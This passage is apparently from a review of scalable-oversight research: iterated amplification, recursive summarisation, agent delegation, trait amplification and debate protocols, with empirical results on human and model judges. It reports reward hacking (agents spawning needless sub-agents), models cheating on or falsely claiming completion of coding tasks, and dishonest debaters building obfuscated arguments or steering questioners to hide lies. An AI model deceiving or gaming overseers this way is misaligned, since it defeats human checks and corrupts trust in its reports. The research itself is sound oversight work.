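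A hand-coded algorithm took the place of the person. For 13 shuffles, it asks where the item will be after six, then where an item starting from there will be after six more, and finally looks up the last move in the table. The model answers the two six-shuffle questions, while the look-up is always correct. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The algorithm answers some questions with the main model's help, and the system records every step.
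2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the algorithm.
3. The second model answers many more questions with the main model's help.
4. The main model learns to give those answers directly.

For comparison, the team also trained models on the true answers. Amplification worked on all five puzzles and needed at most modestly more training steps, although each question took about twice as much computation. The second model learned the splitting rules for each puzzle from only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm, whereas learning from true answers took tens of millions of examples, more than any human expert could supply.

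Accuracy did fall slightly at each level. The main model was always a little less accurate than the answers it was imitating, and those answers were a little less accurate than the easier ones they were built from. In the shuffle puzzle, each level uses two answers from the level below. If imitation spoils a share e of answers at every level and errors are independent, accuracy at level d is

```
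(1 − e)^(2^d − 1)
```

The longest shuffle questions are at level 5, where the exponent is 31. The model would be right 97 per cent of the time if one answer in 1,000 were spoiled at each level, and 73 per cent if one in 100 were.

A model can also match its training answers without being right. The algorithm returned a question mark when sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, so a model that always replied with a question mark would have matched all of those answers without solving anything. Because the model moved on to larger puzzles whenever it matched 85 per cent of its training answers, the team excluded question marks from that count.

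In the route puzzle, the algorithm can build an answer from the main model's own answer to the same question. To find the first stop on the way from one point to another, it asks the model for that first stop. It then sometimes compares the reply with a random neighbouring point and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. Without the random alternatives, the model could keep being trained on the same wrong first stop. The comparison uses the model's own estimates of distance, but those estimates are grounded in look-ups of which points are directly connected.

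These puzzles don't test the most doubtful parts of the proposal. The algorithm always split questions sensibly, and the team could measure whether training had worked because it knew the right answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would split them. The practice questions also have to cover every sub-question that might come up. The team could arrange this for puzzles, but on real tasks an unfamiliar sub-question could get a poor answer that then becomes part of the training data.

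### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried summarising books, a task with no single right answer. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this step on the results until one summary covered the whole book.

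People trained the model by writing summaries for it to copy or by choosing the better of two it had written. Above the lowest level, they worked from the model's summaries instead of the book. This saved a lot of time, because reading and summarising a whole book took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

The drawback was that people judged each summary only against the text it summarized, so errors at one level were treated as fact at the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Anyone judging the summary at the next level up would have had to accept the proposal as fact, and might have marked down a summary that left it out.

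Wu and colleagues wanted to let people consult the book when the summaries were confusing, but their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so a new version of the experiment could supply the original text at every level.

To test their models, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, write their own summaries, and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15 per cent scored 5, but its average score was well below that of the human summaries. The model often listed events without showing how they were connected. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than its work on any single step, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating as the model summarised its own summaries.

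Wu and colleagues got disappointing results from training on the upper levels of the tree. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that poor lower-level summaries made the work harder to judge, since people agreed less when the input was less coherent. But the researchers could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug, so the evidence that the model's own errors caused it is weak. They also found that extra training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up.

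The project left out the distillation step, in which a model would have learned to summarize a book directly, so people could still trace a fact in the final summary down the tree to the original passage.

### Is splitting or solving easier to learn?

In the 2018 experiments, one model learned to split questions and combine the answers, while another learned to answer questions directly. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared how easily a small model could learn splitting and solving from a larger one in *Divide-or-Conquer?*. They trained copies of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-3.5 at either splitting or solving, and used GPT-3.5 itself for the other task. The table gives scores out of 100 on school maths problems (GSM8K), reading questions (DROP) and questions that combine two facts (Bamboogle).

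| Splits the question | Solves it | Maths | Reading | Two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, no extra training | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, no extra training | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to solve | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Vicuna learned to split questions about as well as GPT-3.5 but remained far behind at solving them, probably because solving takes more knowledge. A model can split "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" into two questions about age without knowing either player's age. However, the solver both answered the sub-questions and combined the answers, so the test doesn't show which was harder to learn.

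The evidence that splitting skills carry over to new subjects is mixed. A splitter trained on maths scored 51 on the reading test, about halfway between untrained Vicuna and GPT-3.5. A splitter trained on reading scored 63.2 on maths, barely above untrained Vicuna's 62.9. Solvers did much worse, and one trained on reading scored 11.3 on maths, less than half the score of an untrained solver.

Training Vicuna to split questions also made it worse at answering them. When the trained model did both, its maths score was 6.0, compared with 28.4 for the model without this training. This supports using separate models for splitting and answering, at least with small models of that period.

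The best splitter on the reading test was trained only on sub-questions that had led GPT-3.5 to the known correct answer. It scored 58.0, better than GPT-3.5. Screening like this keeps many mistakes out of the training data, but it requires a known correct answer, and iterated amplification is meant for questions where nobody has one.

### Training agents to delegate

More recent work trains one model for every role. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) let an agent start copies of itself, give each one a sub-task and use the results. The copies can start further copies. Every agent in the tree receives a reward:

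```
reward = own success + λ × share of its sub-agents that succeed
```

The number λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. If λ is 0.4 and an agent succeeds along with three of its four sub-agents, the agent receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3.

The bonus is based on the share of sub-agents that succeed because basing it on the number that succeed led to cheating. With a count, an agent with ten successful sub-agents could receive 5 instead of 1.4. The model learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate fell sharply after about 40 training steps.

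Gandhi and colleagues compared delegating agents with single agents on three tasks: a crafting game in which making one item requires making others first, questions about long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* sessions, and web research. The times are averages over tasks where both kinds of agent had some success.

| Task | Score, single agent | Score, delegating agent | Time, single agent | Time, delegating agent |
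|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, hardest level | 20% | 88% | 180 s | 73 s |
| Long transcripts | 20 out of 100 | 32 out of 100 | 13 s | 175 s |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 13 s | 233 s |

The crafting result is the most impressive, because both agents had trained only on medium puzzles and the single agent had enough context for the hard ones. The other gains are harder to interpret. During training, the single agent could not fit a transcript into its context, so it learned to search for words and patterns instead of reading. The web research test had only 50 questions. On those that both agents solved, the delegating agent took 121 steps and the single agent took five, so some of the delegating agent's advantage may come from the extra computation.

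Delegation saves time only when sub-tasks can run in parallel. In the crafting game, 84 per cent of delegated tasks ran in parallel. In web research, where each search usually depended on the last, only 1.6 per cent did.

Judging each sub-agent on its own task improved the training. On the medium crafting puzzles, the success rate was 89 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when sub-agents were judged on the top agent's result. A program could check every sub-task in that game. For the transcripts and web research, GPT-5-mini judged the sub-agents, so its mistakes could affect what they learned.

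All three tasks also had known final answers, which makes this training safer than iterated amplification in one respect. A wrong final answer loses reward even if every agent in the tree accepted it, whereas amplification would train the model to repeat it. The agents also keep delegating after training, so reviewers still have a record of the sub-tasks.

### Do a model's habits grow stronger?

Training on model answers can pass on habits as well as factual mistakes. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

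In most of Roe and colleagues' experiments, each new model started as a copy of the original and learned to imitate its predecessor. Traits usually faded or stayed level. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points above its starting level on a 100-point scale. In the runs that used documents instead of chat replies, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials.

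The exceptions were fragile. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but almost disappeared when it was trained on 26. Growth also tended to make the output less coherent, and the most superstitious model wrote little except lucky emojis.

Traits grew much more reliably when the team kept training the same model to prefer its latest replies to those of the original model. Many of these models still wrote coherently, so users might not notice that anything was wrong. Starting each round from the original model removed most of the growth.

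OpenAI had a similar problem with its book summaries. After reward training, one model strongly favoured summaries that began "X reflects". The team therefore started each new round of reward training from a model trained on human-written examples, rather than from the best reward-trained model. Christiano and colleagues expected many real uses of amplification to rely on rewards, so this precaution may matter there too.

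The experiments with traits resemble only half of iterated amplification, because nobody split the questions or combined the answers. Combining answers could make a habit more or less common. Suppose a habit appears independently in 10 per cent of sub-answers, and a recomposer reads five. If one affected sub-answer is enough to affect the combined answer, the habit will appear in 41 per cent of the training answers and, after another round, in 93 per cent. If at least three affected sub-answers are needed, the rate will fall below 1 per cent in the first round. Christiano's reliability amplification aims for the second outcome, but it can't achieve this if all the copies share the habit.

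The 2018 system also kept updating the same model, while the main imitation experiments by Roe and colleagues started afresh each time. They used small data sets and only 12 test questions for each trait, so larger training runs might behave differently.

### Can good behaviour survive many rounds?

In 2018, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system made entirely of well-behaved parts could still behave badly. He warned that he might have misunderstood Christiano's proposal. His main example was a group of good people who each carry out one small step of a huge computation. If none of them understands what the computation is for, their good intentions can't influence what it does.

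Imitation adds to the difficulty. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but Yudkowsky thought only an extremely powerful and already dangerous AI could produce one. He asked how quickly safety declines as the copy becomes less exact. A copy that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise like the person might be safe, but one that merely seemed human to an observer could differ from the person in any way the observer couldn't detect.

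Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo. Suppose a Go program improves when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training a network to produce the result of a long run immediately, and then running it for longer still, won't produce unlimited improvement if the program can evaluate moves only by its own estimates. Yudkowsky thought amplification had the same limit. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers that way.

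Christiano also accepted that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and that exact imitation isn't realistic. He argued that harmful aims come from particular pressures in training. He wanted to start with weak agents that lacked such aims, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. In each round, the combined system would be more capable than the model it was training, so it could supervise that model and examine how it reached its decisions. Other methods would search for situations in which the model might behave badly. Christiano considered both checks hard to develop, and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

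The disagreement therefore depends on whether supervisors can remove faults as fast as training adds them. With no repairs, a 1 per cent risk of a lasting fault in each round would leave most models faulty after 100 rounds. But if supervisors had a 50 per cent chance of removing each existing fault in every round, the share of faulty models would stay at about 1 per cent. A mediocre check could therefore stop faults from accumulating, as long as it had some chance of catching each one.

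The results with traits give Christiano some support, since most traits did not grow when each model started afresh. But another model could recognise and score those traits, whereas Yudkowsky was most worried about faults that nobody could see. In iterated amplification, the supervisor is a person assisted by copies of the previous model. If the person and all the copies have the same blind spot, a fault could pass every check in every round.

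## What if a sub-answer cannot be judged, or is meant to mislead?

Decomposed oversight depends on someone being able to tell whether a sub-answer is right, and a dishonest model can exploit questions where nobody can. It can build a false argument in which every step looks almost certainly true, so a reviewer would have to check nearly all the steps to find the bad one. Researchers have designed debates between two models in which such arguments should lose, but a correct argument also loses if too many of its steps could each overturn the conclusion. In a test of debate published in October 2026, people chose the right answer 41 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 58 per cent afterwards, but some model judges got worse.

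### Sub-questions that still need judgment

An answerer can cause problems even when it is honest. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe. The paper assumes that these agents are not trying to sabotage the research. The agents' research ends in a single estimate, the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Nobody can safely test that estimate by releasing the agent and waiting to see what it does.

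Some sub-questions are easy to check, such as whether an experiment's code works. But another might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model reveals about the new agent. Experts could read everything available and still disagree, and a wrong answer would undermine any conclusion that relied on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that iterated amplification and debate both assume that one person can judge each sub-question clearly and correctly. The physicians who graded HealthBench answers disagreed on more than a fifth of cases, even though their questions were much narrower.

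Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting a question helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. Having easier parts is also not enough if the conclusion depends on every part being right, because the chances of a mistake add up across the parts. Splitting might still be worthwhile, because experts who disagree about the whole could find out which part they disagree about.

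Training can make these errors harder to notice. A model trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes it still makes are mostly ones they miss. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every sub-answer is sound, someone still has to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how such agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

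They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose we put the chance that the agent is scheming at 20 per cent before seeing the papers, and a safe agent is twice as likely as a scheming one to produce each good result. If the papers are independent, ten good results multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02 per cent.

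Now suppose the shared theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce good results as often as a safe one. The chance of scheming after ten good results is then about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times as high. A thousand papers based on the same theory would only lower it to 2.4 per cent. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

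A recomposer that knew about the assumption could turn it into a separate sub-question and ask what each paper would show if the theory were false. An assumption that nobody has noticed is harder to handle. The agents may share training data, the reviewers may share biases, and the whole field may share a method. Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal the link. For example, two papers could each have an independent 50% chance of being wrong, while a third is wrong if exactly one of them is, and right otherwise. Every pair would look independent, even though knowing whether any two papers were wrong would be enough to work out whether the third was.

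An overseer could reduce the problem by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever selected them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation in which one agent runs a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how much of the original findings the new studies had preserved. People would have fewer papers to check, but an assumption shared across the original research could carry over into the new studies.

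### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Models already give some false answers despite having evidence that they are false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 claimed in 29 per cent of samples that it had finished the task.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses a second model to expose false answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large change to a computer program. One model writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces through the function, and the second challenges a step that calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version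 of the library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the program.

This works only if the honest model can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often prevent this with what they call an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong.

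Suppose, for example, that a model falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. A composite number must have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 92.9 for 8,633. So the model splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true, but the last one, about the numbers from 84 to 92, is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

Anyone can find this flaw with a calculator. But if the number is a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing a factor, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time. If the model splits every range in half, ten times over, it ends up with 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. An honest opponent who doesn't know where the factor lies can say only that each claim has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. Even a judge who could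 settle 50 of the claims would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding the false one.

In a question tree, each of 1,024 answerers could honestly report that its claim was 99.9 per cent likely to be true. A recomposer that treated the answers as independent would calculate a 37 per cent chance that all of them were true, when the real chance is zero. Barnes explained in a comment that iterated amplification has the same weakness. A decomposition can include questions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and an overseer can't always tell a bad tree of this kind from a good one without unpacking all of it.

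Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the prime-number trick itself to fool a judge, since an opponent could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about arguments over physics questions, such as what happens to a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

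The judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments can be just as long as misleading ones. A physicist may know an answer from experience but need dozens of steps to justify it to a layperson. Two honest arguments in the project already had 20 to 30 claims each when less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

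The evidence is informal. The people who built the arguments belonged to the project or worked for it, and Barnes said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She also said the strategy might come more naturally to models than to people.

An answerer can also mislead with true statements. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every round about which side's conclusion is better, given all the answers so far. An honest debater who finds nothing false in the individual claims can then dispute what they imply. For ambiguous statements, they proposed saving a copy of the model that made the statement and letting the opponent question the copy later. The copy would not know which branch the debate had followed, so it couldn't change its meaning to fit that branch. Both rules could also be used in a question tree, but neither helps locate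 the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to make the debaters write down every step of their argument in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed this in 2023 and called it doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater no longer has to search through unstated steps, so it can find the faulty step with a manageable amount of computation, and the human judge can concentrate on that step.

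The drawback is the length of the argument. In the programming example, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's reasoning is short. If each of 1,000 reasoning steps needed 1,000 steps of explanation, the model would have to write out a million steps. A question tree is supposed to avoid this by expanding only the branches that matter.

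### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate keeps the branches but no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. A prover, called Alice, splits the claim. An estimator, called Bob, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
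3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. The rules calculate what Bob's new probabilities imply about the claim above. If they differ from his earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses. If they differ in the other direction, Bob gains.
5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the process returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that sub-claim.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a person judges the last sub-claim, and the rules compare Bob's probability with that verdict.

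Suppose Bob says a claim is 30 per cent likely and Alice replies that this is too low. If his probabilities for her sub-claims imply 80 per cent, she gains in proportion to the 50-point difference. Bob could avoid this by giving low probabilities to the sub-claims too, but Alice can then pursue one of them until a person settles it. The stakes rise every round, so when Bob's false probabilities are exposed, an honest Alice can win back more than she has lost.

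Obfuscation no longer gives an advantage. Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each one a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, says that his figure is too low and sends it to the human judge, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so it is enough for Bob to be honest about his uncertainty.

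Bob can also state how the sub-claims are linked, because he gives a probability to every combination of true and false answers. Barnes and Christiano's rules had a simpler version, in which a debater could say that one claim was 50 per cent likely but that a second was certainly false if the first was true. Bowkis and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic in writing that existing schemes can't combine linked sub-answers, although the debater still has to know about the link. Bob's approach also takes a lot of computation. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and the proof's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion.

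The proof has other limits. It shows that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can hold down her average reward using moderately more computation than she does. But the procedure that constructs this Bob needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find a good Bob some other way. The guarantee also applies only on average across many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on any one of them.

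### When the guarantee applies

An honest Alice is sure to do well only if she can answer all her own sub-claims and split every claim in a stable way. A split is stable if small chances of error in the sub-answers cannot add up to a large chance of error in the conclusion. In symbols, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

```
probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε
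```

The limit must hold however the errors are linked. A smaller ρ means a more stable split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in a version dated July 2026 because an earlier definition had led to an error in their main theorem.

They use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The table applies the definition to a version of this example with 99 studies, and to the loan applicant whose payment record the lender checks one year at a time.

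| Conclusion | What would overturn it | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each sub-answer has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant missed payments, based on two of five years | Both reports being wrong | 1 | 1% |
| Most studies support the drug (66 of 99) | 17 of the 66 being wrong | About 4 | About 4% |
| The applicant missed no payments in five years | Any of 5 reports being wrong | 5 | 5% |
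| Most studies support the drug (50 of 99) | Any of the 50 being wrong | 50 | 50% |
| A proof with 1,000 steps is correct | Any step being wrong | 1,000 | 100% |

The clean payment record has a ρ of 5 and the bad one has a ρ of only 1, so stability depends on the answer as well as the question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect small values of ρ in empirical science and legal arguments, where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion. Long proofs are at the other extreme. The researchers suggest that models could write mathematical sub-claims as proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for the rest. But many practical questions fall between these cases. For example, in the review of software subscriptions, a recommendation to cancel a tool is wrong if even one important program depends on it.

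If Alice can't find a stable split, the protocol rejects her argument even when it is correct. It still rejects dishonest arguments, so it errs toward caution, but an overseer would miss many true answers.

Stability also doesn't solve the problem of the ten papers. If all ten are favourable and a majority decides the question, five would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 2. But each paper has at least a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, because the shared theory might be wrong. The definition then guarantees only that the conclusion has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. This limit doesn't depend on the papers being independent, but it would be the same with a hundred favourable papers.

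### A simpler debate with the same limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol for the same stable questions. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that too many of the sub-claims could each overturn the conclusion, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim to examine.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical method, when most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of her 66 sub-claims must be false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one at random. Alice must then defend the claim he picks by splitting it again. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, where a person can judge it. About 190 such debates would give a 95 per cent chance of exposing Alice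 at least once. By comparison, a full tree with 99 sub-claims under every claim would have 970,299 claims at the bottom.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the method, Bob would have to check all 50. He can instead object that her case is too fragile, and she then loses even if she's right, as she would with an unstable split in prover-estimator debate.

This version has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Following the rules honestly is each model's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need a strategy tailored to Alice. The guarantee also holds for each question rather than on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns verdicts. For questions without a stable split, researchers would therefore need further assumptions about how people judge, not just better debate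 rules.

The calculation also assumes that the person at the bottom is always right. If that person wrongly rejected one true claim in 100, an honest Alice would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one wrong rejection in 190 debates. The judge could require several rejections before deciding against her, but would then need many more debates, because even a dishonest Alice might be exposed in only 1.6 per cent of them. The disputed judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues would therefore be a problem for debate even if the dishonest model could never hide a flaw.

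### Training models to follow the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, played Alice and Bob on questions about long passages. Larger models, including GPT-5-mini, judged the claims at the bottom of the tree by majority vote over several checks. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Bob learned to match his probabilities to these verdicts, and Alice learned to earn rewards.

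The debates did not produce truthful or reliable reasoning. The models either learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that revealed nothing useful. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may fail to find a good strategy even when one exists in theory, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure.

A model with 1 billion parameters is poor evidence for that last claim. Even before training, Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the scoring counted some of these failures as perfect forecasts. The training also differed from the theoretical game, since Bob learned from the verdicts on sub-claims and not from the rewards that he and Alice were competing for. The result shows that a simple version of the protocol can fail, but a more capable model might do better.

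### How well judges do against stronger models

Most experiments have tested ordinary debate, where two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. They often compare it with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. If nobody challenges the sub-answers in a question tree, it is closer to consultancy than to debate.

By 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had tested weak models as judges of stronger ones. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this study and two others found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone when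 the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger test with people and newer models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true statement and a false one before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

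| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. However, the consultancy group started out more accurate than the debate group, so it had less room to improve. After a debate, people were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Weighting some votes in a group more than others raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent, the best result for human judges.

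Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not clearly significant either.

Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study with 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

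The gap in ability between judge and debater matters, but a wider gap doesn't simply make debate less useful. In Carro and colleagues' test, people were among the judges furthest below the debaters in ability, and they gained the most of the three in the table. With model judges, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy only if the judge was above a minimum level of ability. Three pairs met this condition:

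- Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5
- Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash
- the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, judged by the 35-billion-parameter version

All three judges were fairly close to the models they judged, so these results don't show how debate would work across a very large gap.

The weakest judges may do better with a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judges but lowered them by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for stronger ones. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed series of steps than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. A test with a second pair of models could not confirm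 the pattern because its judges were too similar in ability. An agreed answer would be dangerous if both models made the same mistake or tried to mislead the judge.

### What a critic needs

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a more specific explanation of when debate works, based on tests with code and logic problems that a program could check. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to verify what the critic said. In two pairs of models where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked the answers much less often once the critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony instead of a claim to investigate.

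A critic that is right may still fail to convince the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weak model to judge a stronger one on mathematics. Critics were slow to learn how to convince the judge that a correct solution was correct, and found it much easier to learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. An honest opponent of an obfuscated argument is in an even worse position, because it can't point to a particular mistake.

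These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Three turns of 100 words are too short to contain hundreds of sub-claims, and Guan and Hou chose reading questions that they expected anyone with basic comprehension to be able to answer. A better test would use a question whose answer both models know and the judge does not, with a false argument too large to search for errors. Barnes and Christiano's physics questions come closer to this, but their debaters were people.

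A system with only one answerer needs some other protection. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes accepting a claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. This limit has to hold whatever was said earlier in the conversation, because the model's replies can influence which question comes next. A question tree has the same weakness if the decomposer writes new sub-questions after reading earlier answers. A dishonest answerer could then steer the decomposer away from questions that would expose a lie.

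Adding a critic may take little extra work. On the code and logic problems, one independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore assign one critic to each important sub-answer, after testing whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This would help catch errors such as a misread price or a faulty line of code, but it would do little against an obfuscated argument.
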